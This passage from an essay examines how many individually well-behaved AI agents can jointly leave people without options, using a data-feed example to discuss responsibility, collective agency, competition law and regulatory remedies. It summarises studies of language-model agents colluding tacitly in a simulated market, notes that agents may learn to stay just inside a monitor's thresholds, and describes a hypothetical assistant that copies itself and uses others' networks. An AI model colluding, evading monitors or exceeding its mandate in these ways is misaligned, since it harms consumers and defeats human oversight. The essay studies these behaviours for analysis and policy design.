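As Großmann acknowledges, none of these studies establishes that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with, so the groups' failures may partly reflect flaws in their members. The applicants' case avoids this weakness because we can stipulate that every agent obeys the rules. The 198 agents make no threats and leave nobody worse off than before, yet thousands of people may have no acceptable alternative to the feed. This shows that a group of agents can produce a bad outcome even when each one behaves well, but a constructed example cannot show how often that happens.

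Whether alignment composes also depends on how we define it. If we call an agent aligned only when it never contributes to a harmful joint result, alignment composes almost by definition, but we cannot tell whether an agent is aligned without knowing what all the others do. Großmann also argues against such definitions because, if any bad outcome counts as misalignment, the word becomes a label for failure in general and we can no longer test for it. With a narrower definition, we can test one agent at a time, but a population of agents that pass may still produce the shortage.

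Some rules hold for a whole population if each agent follows them. If no agent makes threats, there are no threats in the population. But a requirement that at least 3,000 places come without the feed concerns a total. We could check it one provider at a time only if someone divided the total up in advance, for example by having each of the 200 providers keep 15 of its 50 places free of the feed. Whoever chose the number 15 would have to know that 3,000 people object. Rules for individual agents can therefore prevent the shortage if someone with a view of the whole population sets them.

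A related proposal is to train agents to avoid side effects. Krakovna and colleagues, whom Großmann cites, suggest that an agent should preserve the ability to carry out future tasks. This idea could be extended to preserving other people's options, but Großmann thinks that is much harder to implement in open social environments than in controlled tests. One reason, in the feed example, is that an agent measuring its own side effects would find that it had removed at most 50 of 10,000 possible ways out.

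### Aligned for whom?

LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that it makes little sense to call a system aligned without saying whose values we are measuring it against, how close a match we require and what we would give up to get it. A system can fall short in three ways: it may have the wrong objective, people may lack the information to oversee it, or it may serve some people at the expense of others. LaCroix uses "principal" more broadly than usual, and it can include people whom a system merely affects. A provider's agent may have the objective its provider intended and report accurately on everything it does, yet still serve some people at the expense of others.

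This suggests a stronger rule for individual agents, that each should give the applicants' interests the same weight as its provider's. Suppose again that a customer's data are worth $5 a month to the provider, and that an objector values her privacy at $8. If objectors would fill its 50 places, an agent following this rule would drop the feed without waiting for others, because the customers would gain $400 a month and the provider would lose $250. Once 58 agents had done so one after another, every objector would have a suitable place, and the remaining agents would have no reason to drop the feed.

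So a rule for individual agents could work even though no agent can end the shortage alone. But the agent would have to predict which customers would come. If its present customers stayed, only about 15 of the 50 would object, and their gain of about $120 would not outweigh the provider's loss. More seriously, few providers would keep an agent that gave away their income when they could choose a more loyal one. Anthropic does not ask this much of Claude, since it does not want Claude to represent the other side's interests in a negotiation.

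All these rules concern what one agent does to the people it deals with. They don't cover the structure that many interactions produce, including who holds power in it and how many options people have left. Suppose 9,900 people share their data and 100 applicants avoid the feed. The two remaining providers may then be able to buy software that infers a good deal about those 100 from details they cannot avoid revealing, such as their address and device. No one would have broken a promise to them, and it is not obvious that drawing conclusions from lawfully obtained data wrongs anybody. Yet a place without the feed would protect them less because so many others had accepted the feed.

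A complaint about a structure is harder to press than a complaint about an interaction. If a provider deceives an applicant, she has a claim against that provider, whatever anyone else thinks. But she probably has no similar claim to any particular number of places without the feed. People who don't mind the feed also have a say in that number, since the feed may make their service cheaper. She would have to persuade them that 100 places are too few.

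## Is there really no one to hold responsible?

An applicant may have no claim against any single provider, but other parties also helped cause the shortage. In *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, the political theorist Iris Marion Young (2003) calls the usual way of assigning responsibility for a harm the liability model. Under this model, we look for someone whose action caused the harm, and we blame them if they acted voluntarily and knew enough about the situation. Apart from the providers, the candidates are the developer of a model that many agents run on, the operator of the marketplace, and the state. For each of them, we can ask what it chose, what it could have foreseen and what it could have changed.

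### The providers

Each of the 198 providers chose to let an AI agent set its terms but may not have chosen the feed. It may only have told the agent to increase revenue. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *How to Count AIs* that AI agents make innumerable decisions that no human reviews, and that sparing people those decisions is the purpose of delegating. Still, a provider can read its own terms and tell its agent to change them, so it can't plead ignorance of the feed for long.

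It is harder to say what a provider could have foreseen about the shortage. When the first 20 agents in the threshold example begin to require the feed, 9,000 places are still available without it, so their providers have no reason to expect any harm. A provider whose agent joins in the ninth and last round could see that only 1,000 places without the feed remain, but by then 2,000 people are missing out.

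The 20 agents that join in the seventh round are in between. If they had all held back, the feed would have stopped spreading at 140 providers, leaving exactly enough places for the 3,000 people who object. But their providers could not have known this without knowing how many people object, and no provider knew that.

### A developer who could have stopped it

Suppose the 20 agents that start the process all run on one developer's model, and their policy comes from how the developer trained it, not from anything the providers told them. If the developer stops the model from asking for data unprompted, none of the 20 will start, so none of the 178 waiting agents will follow.

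None of the 20 agents is pivotal, because the other 19 would have started the process without it, but the developer is, because one decision changes all 20. If 20 independent developers had each supplied one agent, none of them would have had this power. The table shows what happens as more agents change their policy, assuming 3,000 people object.

| Agents among the 20 that change | Providers that end up requiring the feed | Places without the feed | Objectors who miss out |
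|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 198 | 100 | 2,900 |
| 1 | 197 | 150 | 2,850 |
| 10 | 188 | 600 | 2,400 |
| 19 | 179 | 1,050 | 1,950 |
| 20 | 0 | 10,000 | 0 |

With one shared model, a single decision is enough to move the outcome from the top row to the bottom row. With 20 models, 19 developers could reform theirs and nearly 2,000 people would still miss out.

Which providers use a model matters as much as how many do. Suppose that the developer's model runs on 20 of the waiting agents instead, and that the developer stops them from ever requiring the feed. If they are the 20 that would have followed first, the feed never spreads beyond the original 20 providers, and 9,000 places come without it. If they are the 20 that would have followed last, the other 178 providers still adopt the feed, and only 1,100 places come without it. The developer has a tenth of the market in both cases, and it could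 not tell from its customer list which case it is in.

When the developer acts also matters. If the developer changes the 20 agents that started the process only after all 198 providers have adopted the feed, and the other agents don't reconsider, the change frees 1,000 places, but 1,900 objectors still miss out.

The developer can test its model before release and find out that the model asks for data whatever others do. It cannot easily predict how 178 agents running on its competitors' models will react, so although the shortage would not have happened without its choice, it has a fair excuse the first time. Its responsibility would also shrink if each of the 20 providers had told its agent to require the feed, because the developer could then have prevented the shortage only by training its model to refuse a lawful instruction.

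### When do many agents count as one?

If one developer can change 20 agents at once, we might regard them as a single agent. The applicants would then face something closer to the identifiable coercer that Nozick and Hayek require.

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proposes that a group of agents counts as one collective agent if we can successfully predict its behaviour by treating its joint actions as rational and directed at a goal. The members need no leader, and they may not even share a goal. In an actor-critic learning system, for example, the actor chooses actions that the critic will score highly, and the critic tries to make its scores match the reward that the actions really bring. Neither part pursues the reward itself, but the system as a whole behaves as if it did.

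This test would be too easy to pass if a description only had to fit what has already happened. We can describe anything as an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes, but that description predicts nothing. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore require an agent's behaviour to fit its supposed goal in every circumstance their model covers, and they set aside trivial cases where the behaviour never changes.

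All 198 agents require the feed, as we would expect whether one agent is collecting data for 198 providers or 198 agents are each collecting data for their own provider. To tell which it is, we need a case where the two would act differently. Suppose a charity offers $60,000 a month, shared equally among all 200 providers, if at least 60 of them do without the feed. As before, a provider that drops the feed loses $250 a month. A single agent acting for all 198 would drop the feed at 58 providers, because this would cost $14,500 and bring in $59,400. A separate agent that expects the others to keep the feed would keep it too, because dropping it would lose $250 and gain nothing. If the charity makes its offer and no provider drops the feed, the 198 are probably not one agent.

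Agents that run on the same model do not necessarily form a collective agent that could be held responsible. Copies that each do what is best for their own provider, given what the others do, would also ignore the charity's offer. But Jørgensen and colleagues note that other ideas of rationality may suit AI agents that deal with copies of themselves, and show that a group can count as a collective agent under one idea of rationality but not another. For example, if 58 copies each reasoned that the others would decide as it did, they could act like a single agent, all dropping the feed and collecting the money without exchanging a message.

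Courts have a different reason to count agents, because they need to know whom to hold liable. Arbel and colleagues imagine a householder who accepts his AI assistant's offer to speed up his internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself and works with agents from other developers. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the household has been using other people's networks, including a defence contractor's. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody recognises the one that approved the new set-up.

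Arbel and colleagues think the law needs two kinds of identification:

- **Thin identity** connects everything an AI agent does to a human principal, so that courts can hold the right person liable.
- **Thick identity** separates AI agents from one another as lasting units with coherent goals, so that a penalty affects the agent that misbehaved. A penalty on the wrong agent would not deter anything.

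To provide both, Arbel and colleagues propose an "algorithmic corporation", which people would own and AI agents would run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued, and its acts would count in law only if they carried its digital certificate. They expect these corporations to develop coherent goals. Agents need money and computing power, so those that control a corporation will share control only with agents that have the same goals. Corporations that choose badly will lose their resources and disappear.

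On this account, 20 agents that spend from one fund have a reason to act as one, whatever models they run on. The argument is plausible for the long run, but human companies can survive for decades while their managers disagree about the company's purpose. The proposal would also do little for the applicants. In all 198 cases, we already know which agent required the feed and which provider it worked for, but the applicants have nobody to sue because none of the 198 did anything unlawful.

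### Conduct that nobody can trace

Real cases will seldom be this clear-cut. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, imagine a user who asks an AI agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates other agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Nobody can sue the agents, because the law treats software as property. The user gave a harmless instruction and could not supervise what followed, and the developer can reply that its product has many lawful uses. Mukherjee and Chang use the term "accountability chasm" for the inability to trace blame through systems of many agents.

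The problem is worse when the agents that influence one another work for different people. In the threshold example, one agent waits until 100 others require the feed. Its provider may have told it only to increase revenue, and under that same instruction it would never have asked for data if the first 20 agents had not. So its provider's choices alone cannot explain what it did, and the same is true of the other waiting agents. If thousands of agents adjusted to one another all day, it might be hopeless to look for one person whose choice explains what any of them did.

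Mukherjee and Chang suggest that courts examine an AI system's observable features instead of looking for a state of mind. The goals it pursues would stand in for intent, its ability to predict consequences for foresight, and its safeguards for reasonable care. Courts would then trace the causal links between the AI systems and the people who developed, adapted, deployed and used them, and divide the blame among those people.

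Such a map might work fairly well for the feed. It would lead from the agent that waited for 100 others back to the 20 that started. It would end with one developer if all 20 ran on the same model, or with 20 developers if each ran on a different one. In the second case, removing any one developer would make almost no difference. A court could still give each a twentieth of the blame, but only if they had done something blameworthy. Mukherjee and Chang also apply their method to a price-fixing cartel, where somebody has broken the law. The 198 agents only asked for data on lawful terms, so a court could trace their conduct and still find no fault.

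### The marketplace and the state

If the 200 agents deal with applicants through an online marketplace, its operator chose how the marketplace works, including whether applicants can search for places without the feed. The operator can see all 200 sets of terms and, if it offers such a search, how many people use it. It could therefore notice by the sixth round that about 3,000 people want the 3,000 places that remain. It could also act on this, because it sets the terms on which providers may list their places. But if it earns a commission on every place and every place is taken, it has little reason to check.

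For Cohen, the state deliberately upheld the structure by choosing to protect the providers' right to exclude people and to enforce the contracts that follow. The state did not choose the feed, but once the feed is common, it can require providers to report their terms and can change the terms of all 200 at once. In *Responsibility and Global Justice* (Young 2005), an essay on sweatshops, Young explains that an employer who wants to treat workers decently may fear that less scrupulous rivals will undersell him, but need not if the state holds everyone to the same minimum standard. Similarly, if the state set the terms for all providers, a provider could no longer excuse using the feed by saying that it cannot be the only one without it.

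States sometimes have a similar excuse. Young notes that some poorer countries exempt factories in special zones from taxes and regulation because they compete with other poor countries for investment. A government might fear that providers would move abroad if it restricted the feed. This would be a weak excuse if the providers were landlords, because they cannot move their flats abroad.

### Responsible without being to blame

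In her 2003 lecture, Young gives the example of Sandy, a single mother and sales clerk who has to leave her flat because the building's new owner is converting it into flats for sale. After two months of searching, she settles for a one-bedroom flat for herself and her two children, a 45-minute drive from her job. But she has spent her savings on the car she needs to get to work, and cannot pay the deposit of three months' rent that landlords there typically require. She may become homeless, although everyone she has dealt with has followed the normal rules.

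Young considers this an injustice because its causes are social and its effects predictable, whereas being struck by lightning is bad luck. Some people will doubt that there can be an injustice if nobody has acted unjustly, which the philosopher Estlund (2020) calls the culprit problem. One possible answer is that people can demand a justification for an arrangement that others uphold, even if none of those others has done anything seriously wrong, as with the 200 landlords.

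Young thinks that a landlord who discriminates or neglects his buildings deserves blame, but that nobody in particular is to blame for the general shortage of affordable homes. She therefore adds a second idea to the liability model, which she calls political responsibility. Everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust process shares a responsibility to change it. This differs from liability in several ways:

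- It does not clear anyone. When a court convicts one suspect, it usually clears the others, but blaming one landlord does not end everyone else's responsibility for the shortage.
- It questions conditions that people regard as normal, whereas liability treats a harm as a departure from them.
- It is mainly about changing what happens next, not about punishment or compensation.
- It leaves people to judge how to carry it out, because it requires a result and not a particular act.
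- People can discharge it only by acting together.

Young takes the contrast between acts and results from the political philosopher Robert Goodin, who argued that someone can obey every moral rule and still fail in a responsibility because the result has not come about. The 198 agents obey every rule that applies to them individually, so their providers could have failed in a responsibility in this way.

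She also suggests deciding who should do what based on people's connection to the injustice, their power to change it, the privileges they get from it and their interest in ending it. The state, the marketplace operator and a developer whose model runs on the right 20 agents have the most power over the feed. Applicants who don't mind the feed and get a cheaper service because of it are privileged, since they could adapt to a change without serious loss. The objectors have the greatest interest in ending the injustice, and they know that they object, which the providers can't see.

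Young accepts that this makes victims responsible too, though it doesn't mean they are to blame. She reports research on sweatshops which found that employers' monitoring schemes often fail, or even harm workers, when they do not meaningfully involve the workers.

Gädeke (2021), in *Who Should Fight Domination?*, distinguishes moral from political responsibility. People are morally responsible for how they act within a relationship of domination. They are politically responsible if their position helps to sustain the domination, whether they dominate others, are dominated or stand at its edges. They should then acknowledge and undermine that position instead of simply using it. Bystanders who play no part have only a limited duty to support the struggle against domination.

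If the 198 providers dominate the applicants, as Jaarte's account of diffuse collectives suggests, both moral and political responsibility apply. A provider that demands a second feed from customers who have nowhere else to go is morally responsible for that demand. A provider that never makes such a demand has not committed that wrong, but it still has a political responsibility to help end the arrangement that gives it the power to make one.

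Gädeke warns that people who fight domination without attending to power may reproduce domination. A developer that ended the shortage by changing its model, without consulting anyone, would give the applicants what they want but leave them dependent on its goodwill. Young makes a similar point about Sandy's old landlord. If we expected him to find her another flat, we would give building owners more influence over who lives where than they have now.

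### Does a duty shared by everyone bind anyone?

Young anticipates the objection that her account makes "nearly everyone" responsible for "nearly everything". All of us contribute to many processes that harm somebody, and nobody has time to reform them all. The feed raises a further problem. To give every objector a suitable place, 58 providers must drop the requirement, but a duty shared by 198 providers does not specify which 58, so each can say that others should do it.

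Young replies that people should concentrate on the worst injustices and on those they have most power to affect. *Two forms of responsibility* (Beck 2020) agrees with critics who find this too vague to determine what anyone in particular must do. It adds that power and interest often conflict, since those who could change an unjust structure often profit from it, as countries that export fossil fuels do. Similarly, the marketplace operator could change the terms but has little reason to, and the objectors who want them changed have little power to do it. Young answers that people with less power should put pressure on those with more, which is sensible but leaves open how much pressure each person owes.

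*What is My Role in Changing the System?* gives a more definite answer. It argues that we are responsible for structural injustice through our social roles, such as parent, colleague, employer or citizen, and that these roles can justify demands on each of us and show us what to do. For example, an engineer who tests a model before release could check whether it asks for data regardless of what others do, and an official who oversees the market could count the places without the feed. This is an improvement because each of them has a task that nobody else shares, and could fail at it. The argument is less helpful for someone whose role has nothing to do with the problem.

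*Why the Social Connection Model Fails* argues that taking part in an unjust process is neither necessary nor sufficient for political responsibility. It proposes instead that people who take part are responsible unless they have a suitable excuse, and that people who take no part may be responsible too. A provider that would go out of business without the data might then have an excuse, but a wealthy provider would not. This shortens the list of people who must act but does not identify the 58.

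Another reply is that a shared duty may require something definite of each person before anyone has divided it up. No provider has a duty to be one of the 58 until somebody has worked out that 58 are needed and how to choose them. But each can ask its own customers whether they would prefer a place without the feed, and publish the answer. This takes little effort and does not depend on what the others do, so a provider that refuses to ask cannot excuse itself by saying that the task fell to someone else. If all 200 asked, everyone would know that about 3,000 people object.

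We could then reasonably blame that provider, although Young wanted to keep blame out of political responsibility, partly because people who feel accused tend to defend themselves and accuse others when they need to work together. That is a good reason to be careful about what we say in public, but it does not show that nobody deserves blame. Beck argues that blame and political responsibility cannot be kept apart. Drawing on Hannah Arendt's writing about responsibility under the Nazis, he holds that people who reject a political responsibility can be blameworthy unless they are powerless.

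The developer, for example, can say that it did not know how the other agents would react when its model first set off the spread of the feed. If it learns what happened and then sells the unchanged model to providers in the next city, it acts voluntarily and knows enough about the likely result, so it meets both conditions for blame in the liability model.

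## What rules could protect people from it?

A government could try to end the shortage in several ways, whoever is responsible for it. It could guarantee everyone an acceptable alternative to the data feed, require a minimum number of places without the feed, have someone supervise the providers' AI agents as a population, or allow the applicants' own agents to bargain together. To compare these remedies, suppose again that 3,000 of the 10,000 people object to the feed, that 2,900 of them miss out on a place without it, and that each customer's data are worth $5 a month to a provider.

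### Guaranteeing an alternative

In *Independence, Propertylessness, and Basic Income* (2013), the philosopher Karl Widerquist argues that freedom requires the effective power to refuse to cooperate with other people. He thinks that most people in a market economy lack this power because, as Hale had also observed, other people own everything they would need to live on. Widerquist's remedy is a basic income large enough to live on and paid without conditions, because someone who has to look for work to keep her income still cannot refuse to work.

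A basic income would give a worker with a bad employer a way out. It would help the applicants much less. An objector with an extra $1,000 a month would still find that the 100 places without the feed were gone. She could use the money to pay a provider to leave out the feed, but only if some provider offered that.

The city would therefore have to guarantee the service itself. Suppose it offers a decent place without the feed to everyone who asks. It doesn't need to know in advance how many people object, because the objectors come forward. If all 2,900 did, they would leave about 15 empty places at each of the 198 providers, and a provider could fill its places by dropping the feed. Some objectors would then go back, so the city might end up serving far fewer than 2,900 people. This would happen only if the city could serve all 2,900.

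Paying providers to drop the feed would be cheaper. Replacing the data income of 58 providers would cost $14,500 a month, or $1.45 for each of the 10,000 people. But this would reward providers for having asked for data and give the two that never asked a reason to start.

Taxpayers who do not mind the feed could object that they are paying for other people's preferences. Widerquist answers that owners can keep their property only because everyone else has to stay off it, so a tax on owners compensates people for a burden that the owners impose. This is a good answer about who should pay, but it does not settle what counts as an acceptable place. If the city decides, it may offer flats so bad that nobody wants them, and if each applicant decides, the guarantee has no limit. The city could at least check whether objectors take the flats. If thousands stay with the feed instead, the flats are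 probably not good enough, though some objectors may simply mind the feed less than a long journey to work.

The guarantee also leaves the 198 policies in place. If only people who refuse the feed live in the city's flats, others could come to assume that anyone living there has something to hide. This kind of stigma is central to Gädeke's account of domination.

### Keeping a minimum number of exits open

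A government could instead regulate the providers' terms. Under a minimum-exit rule, a regulator acts when the share of places without the feed falls below a set minimum. The share is now 1%. A 30% minimum would mean 3,000 such places, enough for every objector to have one.

The difficulty is choosing the 30%. With a minimum of 10%, 2,000 objectors would still be unable to get a place without the feed. With a minimum of 50%, there would be 2,000 more such places than objectors, and providers would lose $10,000 a month by giving them to people who do not mind sharing their data. Each side would lobby for a different number, and providers are usually better organised than applicants.

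The regulator could keep a waiting list instead of guessing. Every provider would have to tell its customers that they could ask for a place without the feed, and anyone who asked would have to move when one came up, to discourage idle requests. With 80 objectors, the list would soon be empty, because customers who don't mind the feed could swap places with those who do. With 3,000, it would stay at 2,900, and the regulator would know that it had to act and by how much.

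A waiting list reveals a shortage only after the shortage has begun. In the threshold example, the list would be empty for six rounds and reach 1,000 in the seventh. A fixed minimum of 30% would stop the spread at the end of the sixth round, but only if the regulator knew to choose 30%. The regulator could use both, with the waiting list in one city determining the fixed minimum for the next.

Once the regulator has a total, it can divide it equally among the 198 providers, so that each keeps 15 of its 50 places free of the feed. This would cost each provider $75 a month.

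A harder problem is that the rule covers only one clause. The 198 agents could comply and then all adopt some other unwelcome term, such as a ban on taking the provider to court. A regulator can't set a minimum for every clause in every contract, so it would have to concentrate on markets where going without does serious harm, in line with Zwolinski's proposed test by degrees, and leave the sports clubs alone.

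### Laws that already reach joint results

Some competition laws already let an authority respond to the combined effect of many firms' conduct without proof of an agreement. But these laws were written to protect competition, not to ensure that people have a way out, so they don't fully fit the applicants' situation.

In the United Kingdom, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can investigate a whole market. If it finds that any feature of the market, including what many firms do separately, has an adverse effect on competition, it can order every firm in the market to change its terms, even if none has broken a rule. In 2009 its predecessor, the Competition Commission, found that lenders who sold payment protection insurance with their loans faced little competition for it, since hardly anyone shopped around while arranging a loan. The Commission did not accuse the lenders of colluding,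 but it banned all of them from selling the insurance and the loan together. Barclays challenged the ban, and the Commission reconsidered and confirmed it in 2010.

The CMA still uses this power, and its *Annual report on concurrency for 2026* (2026) lists a recent investigation of the cloud services market. But the CMA concedes in its *Update on our approach to market interventions* (2026) that the process can take up to three years. In January 2026 the government consulted on replacing the process's two stages with a single review. The regulatory news service MLex reports that the planned Bill would limit reviews to between 18 and 24 months. The law firm Paul, Weiss, in *UK CMA updates and consolidates guidance on its wide reaching markets regime*, expects the reform to take some years.

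The proposal would also change the test to require the CMA to show an adverse effect on consumers, according to Bristows' *CMA reform proposals put consumers front and centre*. This would suit the applicants better, because the 198 providers might compete hard on price and quality while all requiring the feed. Under the current test, the CMA would have to argue that the providers do not compete over privacy. That is plausible while every place is taken, but it would be simpler to point to 2,900 people who want something and cannot get it.

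Germany introduced a similar power in 2023, in section 32f of its competition act. After an inquiry into a sector, the competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, can impose remedies if it finds a "significant and continuing malfunctioning of competition". It first used the power in March 2025, on the wholesale fuel trade (Bundeskartellamt, 2025). It had found no sign of a specific violation in its inquiry, but was concerned that detailed reports from two price information services, Argus Media and S&P Global, could help sellers settle tacitly on high prices.

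Parliament made the power much stronger from 1 April 2026, in a package against high fuel prices that passed in two weeks. As Rengier and Preetz (2026) explain in *Tackling High Fuel Prices*, the authority could previously impose remedies only on firms that had contributed significantly to the problem, and only if the ordinary rules were likely to be inadequate. Parliament removed both conditions. This matters for the applicants because a provider with 0.5% of the places could easily have denied that its contribution was significant. The authority can also prescribe how firms design their contracts, so an order to keep 15 places free of the feed would be the kind of remedy the law provides for.

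Rengier and Preetz, who advised a major oil company while Parliament was considering the changes, object that firms may now have to bear remedies for problems they did nothing to cause. That would be unfair if the remedy were a punishment, but an order that costs every provider $75 a month is closer to a safety standard, which firms must meet whether or not they have done anything wrong. The objection is stronger against the most severe remedies, such as splitting up a company. The DIHK, the umbrella body of the German chambers of commerce, argues in *Tightening of § 32 f GWB* that only the legislature should have powers this general.

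The fuel case has stalled. SZA's *Major Developments in German Competition Law in the First Half of 2026* (2026), a briefing by a German law firm, reports that in April the Higher Regional Court of Düsseldorf excused the two services from answering the authority's questions until it had decided their appeals. The judges doubted that the authority could issue binding requests for information in such proceedings. They also doubted that it could require the services to remedy the problem, because the services do not trade in fuel themselves. If that view prevails, a German authority might be unable to use section 32f against a marketplace operator or the developer of a widely used model, since neither sells places. The authority has taken the matter to the Federal Court of Justice and suspended the case in the meantime.

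European Union law takes another route. Article 102 of the EU treaty forbids "one or more" firms to abuse a dominant position. In a case about shipping lines in 2000, the Court of Justice held that separate firms can hold such a position together, and that an agreement between them is not indispensable. The leading test comes from 2002, when the EU's General Court overturned the European Commission's ban on a merger between the British tour operators Airtours and First Choice. The Commission had to show three things:

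- each firm can see quickly enough what the others are doing;
- each has a lasting reason not to depart from the common policy, because the others would retaliate;
- neither customers nor outside competitors can upset the arrangement.

The 198 providers meet some of these conditions. Their terms are public, the other two providers are full, and the applicants have nowhere else to go. But no provider keeps the feed out of fear of retaliation, because none would gain by dropping it. The courts also developed the test for markets with a handful of sellers, and although it still stands, authorities have used it mainly to assess mergers. Joint dominance is not illegal in itself, so an authority would still have to prove an abuse, though the treaty does list unfair trading conditions as an example. In 2020 the Commission considered a power like the British one, then chose rules for large digital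 platforms instead.

### Supervising the agents as a population

A supervisor could also watch the agents while they trade and penalise what they do together. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulated market. In each round, two firms, each run by a language-model agent, chose how much of two products to make, and a product's price fell as they made more of it. Such firms can collude without communicating if each leaves one product to the other. The researchers scored each run from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 4 (severe) by comparing how far the firms specialised and how concentrated each product's market became with what would be expected if the firms competed independently.

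The experiment ran the market 90 times under each of three sets of rules, with three pairs of agents on the same model and three pairs on different models. The first set had no rules against collusion. The second added a written ban to the agents' instructions. Under the third, a simple program monitored the firms' output, and another applied penalties that everyone knew beforehand. A firm first received a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of its profit in a round, and finally a temporary exclusion from the market. Firms that went back to competing could earn credits against their fines.

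| Rules | Average collusion score | Runs with severe collusion | Average total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 50.0% | 79,829 |
| Written ban | 3.02 | 44.4% | 76,711 |
| Monitoring and penalties | 1.82 | 5.6% | 66,815 |

The written ban made almost no difference, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents colluded more with it than without it. Penalties reduced collusion for all six pairs. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain that penalties deter collusion when *pS* ≥ Δπ, where *p* is the probability that a firm's collusion leads to a penalty, *S* is the expected size of the penalty and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. A provider earns $250 a month from the feed. Its terms are public, so *p* could be close to 1, and a penalty of about $250 a month would be enough. If an inspector caught only one provider in five, the penalty would have to be $1,250.

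The result is encouraging but limited, because the score measures the same two things the monitor watched, specialisation and concentration. It shows that the agents learnt to avoid what the monitor penalised, but it is weaker evidence that they competed in every other respect. Profits fell, but partly because of the fines. Deterrence was also incomplete. There were 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 exclusions, and 81 of the 90 runs involved at least one penalty. The researchers also acknowledge that agents might learn to stay just inside fixed thresholds, and that a market with two firms leaves out a great deal.

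*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, proposes something similar for real marketplaces. Sellers would have to share their monitoring data with the marketplace, which would look for patterns across all of them, such as prices that rise together, and automatically suspend the agents involved. The report recommends this partly because the agents may not send any messages that could be intercepted. It cites research on German petrol stations in which margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three sellers after the sellers adopted pricing software, although the programs had no way to communicate with each other.

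The proposal depends on an operator whose rules everyone has accepted. Reid and colleagues point out that nobody can watch all the agents on the open internet or halt them across platforms, and that it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it tried. If the 200 providers each sold places on their own websites, there would be nobody to supervise them.

Suspension would also be the wrong penalty here, because each suspended provider would leave 50 people without the service, which is worse for them than the feed. A fine, an order to change the terms, or a delay would avoid this. Reid and colleagues suggest delays for markets where many agents react to one another too fast. If no more than 20 providers could adopt the feed in any month, a supervisor would have had a month after the sixth round to notice that the places had run out.

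A supervisor that looks for coordination will sometimes wrongly report it. Suppose 50 of 1,000 markets are colluding, and a monitor catches 90% of these but also flags 10% of the rest. It will flag 45 colluding markets and 95 innocent ones, so about two thirds of its flags will be false. The 198 providers could easily be among those wrongly flagged. The previous proposal on collusion recommended certifying agents before they enter a market, but that would not remove this risk.

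Starting with mild penalties limits the damage from a false alarm. In the experiment, the system refused 244 requests to exclude a firm, because the evidence had not lasted long enough. It would be better for the supervisor to look for a shortage of places than for coordination, since applicants need help with a shortage however the providers came to have the same terms. If the supervisor watched the waiting list, a false alarm would mean only that people had asked for places they did not much want.

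### Letting delegates bargain together

The applicants could also act for themselves, as workers do when they form a union. If the 2,900 objectors who missed out told their AI agents to cancel together until enough providers dropped the feed, each of the 198 providers would lose about 15 customers. A provider that dropped the feed would lose its data income but could fill its places again, which would pay if each customer brought in more than about $12 a month besides the data. If only 1,000 objectors joined, each provider would lose about five customers, and dropping the feed would pay only if each customer brought in more than $44 a month besides the data.

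This remedy does not need a regulator to set a threshold, because the objectors decide for themselves how much the feed matters to them. But they have to do without the service while they wait, which is much harder for tenants than for members of a sports club. The city's offer of a decent flat would help tenants hold out, as a strike fund helps strikers, even if few ever moved in.

Joint bargaining can conflict with the rules against cartels. In 1983 a group of lawyers in Washington, D.C., who defended poor people at the city's expense, refused to take new cases until the city paid them more. The city gave in, but in 1990 the Supreme Court held that their joint refusal was an illegal boycott, even though each lawyer was entitled to refuse alone. Employees who bargain through a union are exempt from such rules in the United States and the European Union. Private customers have no clear exemption.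 EU cartel law applies only to businesses, so it probably would not cover tenants, but it would cover the company that supplies and coordinates their AI agents.

So the law might allow the separate policies that caused the shortage but restrict the agreement that could end it. An exemption for applicants would fix this, though providers would ask for one too. Employees are exempt because they are usually the weaker side, and that reason applies equally to people who stand to lose a home when the landlord stands to lose one tenant in 50.

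The hardest objection concerns freedom of association. A provider could break the strike by offering a discount to the first few who come back, so the strikers would want to bind one another. Outsiders who benefit without joining would weaken the strike further, which is why unions have often demanded that everyone in a workplace join or pay. Forcing an objector to join such a group, or to stay in it, takes away one choice to give her another. Banning the group would also restrict her freedom of association. A reasonable compromise is that nobody has to join, but those who do can commit for a limited time, say three months. Reid and colleagues list smart contracts, programs that carry out an agreement automatically, as a way for agents to make promises they cannot go back on.

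It is less certain that the agents could organise this. Chugh and colleagues also had a professor's agent arrange one meeting with the agents of seven teaching assistants. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 failed in all ten attempts when it kept its conversations with the assistants separate, but succeeded in nine when it read all the replies together. Agreement among 2,900 agents would probably need a central organiser too, and that organiser would have power over its members. One agent that kept finding excuses could also stall the whole group in many runs.

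### An identifiable coercer

Taxing people to pay for public flats, ordering providers to change their terms, and fining those that refuse are all coercion in the standard sense. If a regulator threatens to fine a provider unless it keeps 15 places without the feed, all six of Nozick's conditions can hold, and the provider would be worse off than before. A libertarian could object that the remedy coerces 198 providers even though nobody coerced the applicants.

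Hale would reply that the state was already using force to uphold the providers' terms, so changing the terms it enforces does not bring coercion into a market that had none. This is right, but it would justify bad rules as easily as good ones, so we also have to compare what each side gains or loses. The comparison is easy for landlords and tenants, since a landlord gives up $75 a month and the tenant gains a home in which nobody collects her data. For sports clubs, the comparison might well weigh against a rule.

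It also helps that people can identify a regulator. They can sue it, appeal against its orders or vote out the government that appointed it, whereas an applicant could do none of this about 198 separate policies. On Pettit's view, power that people control in this way does not dominate them. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) argues that authority over populations of agents needs explicit rules, a record of decisions and the reasons for them, and independent appeals. It warns that biased evaluators or powerful insiders can capture these safeguards too.

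Courts differ in how strictly they review regulators' decisions. According to the law firm Ashurst, British courts can review the outcome of a market investigation only on judicial review grounds, meaning they check whether the decision was lawful, not whether it was correct. German courts have been stricter, and the fuel case shows the downside. Sixteen months after the authority opened the case, drivers had gained nothing from it.

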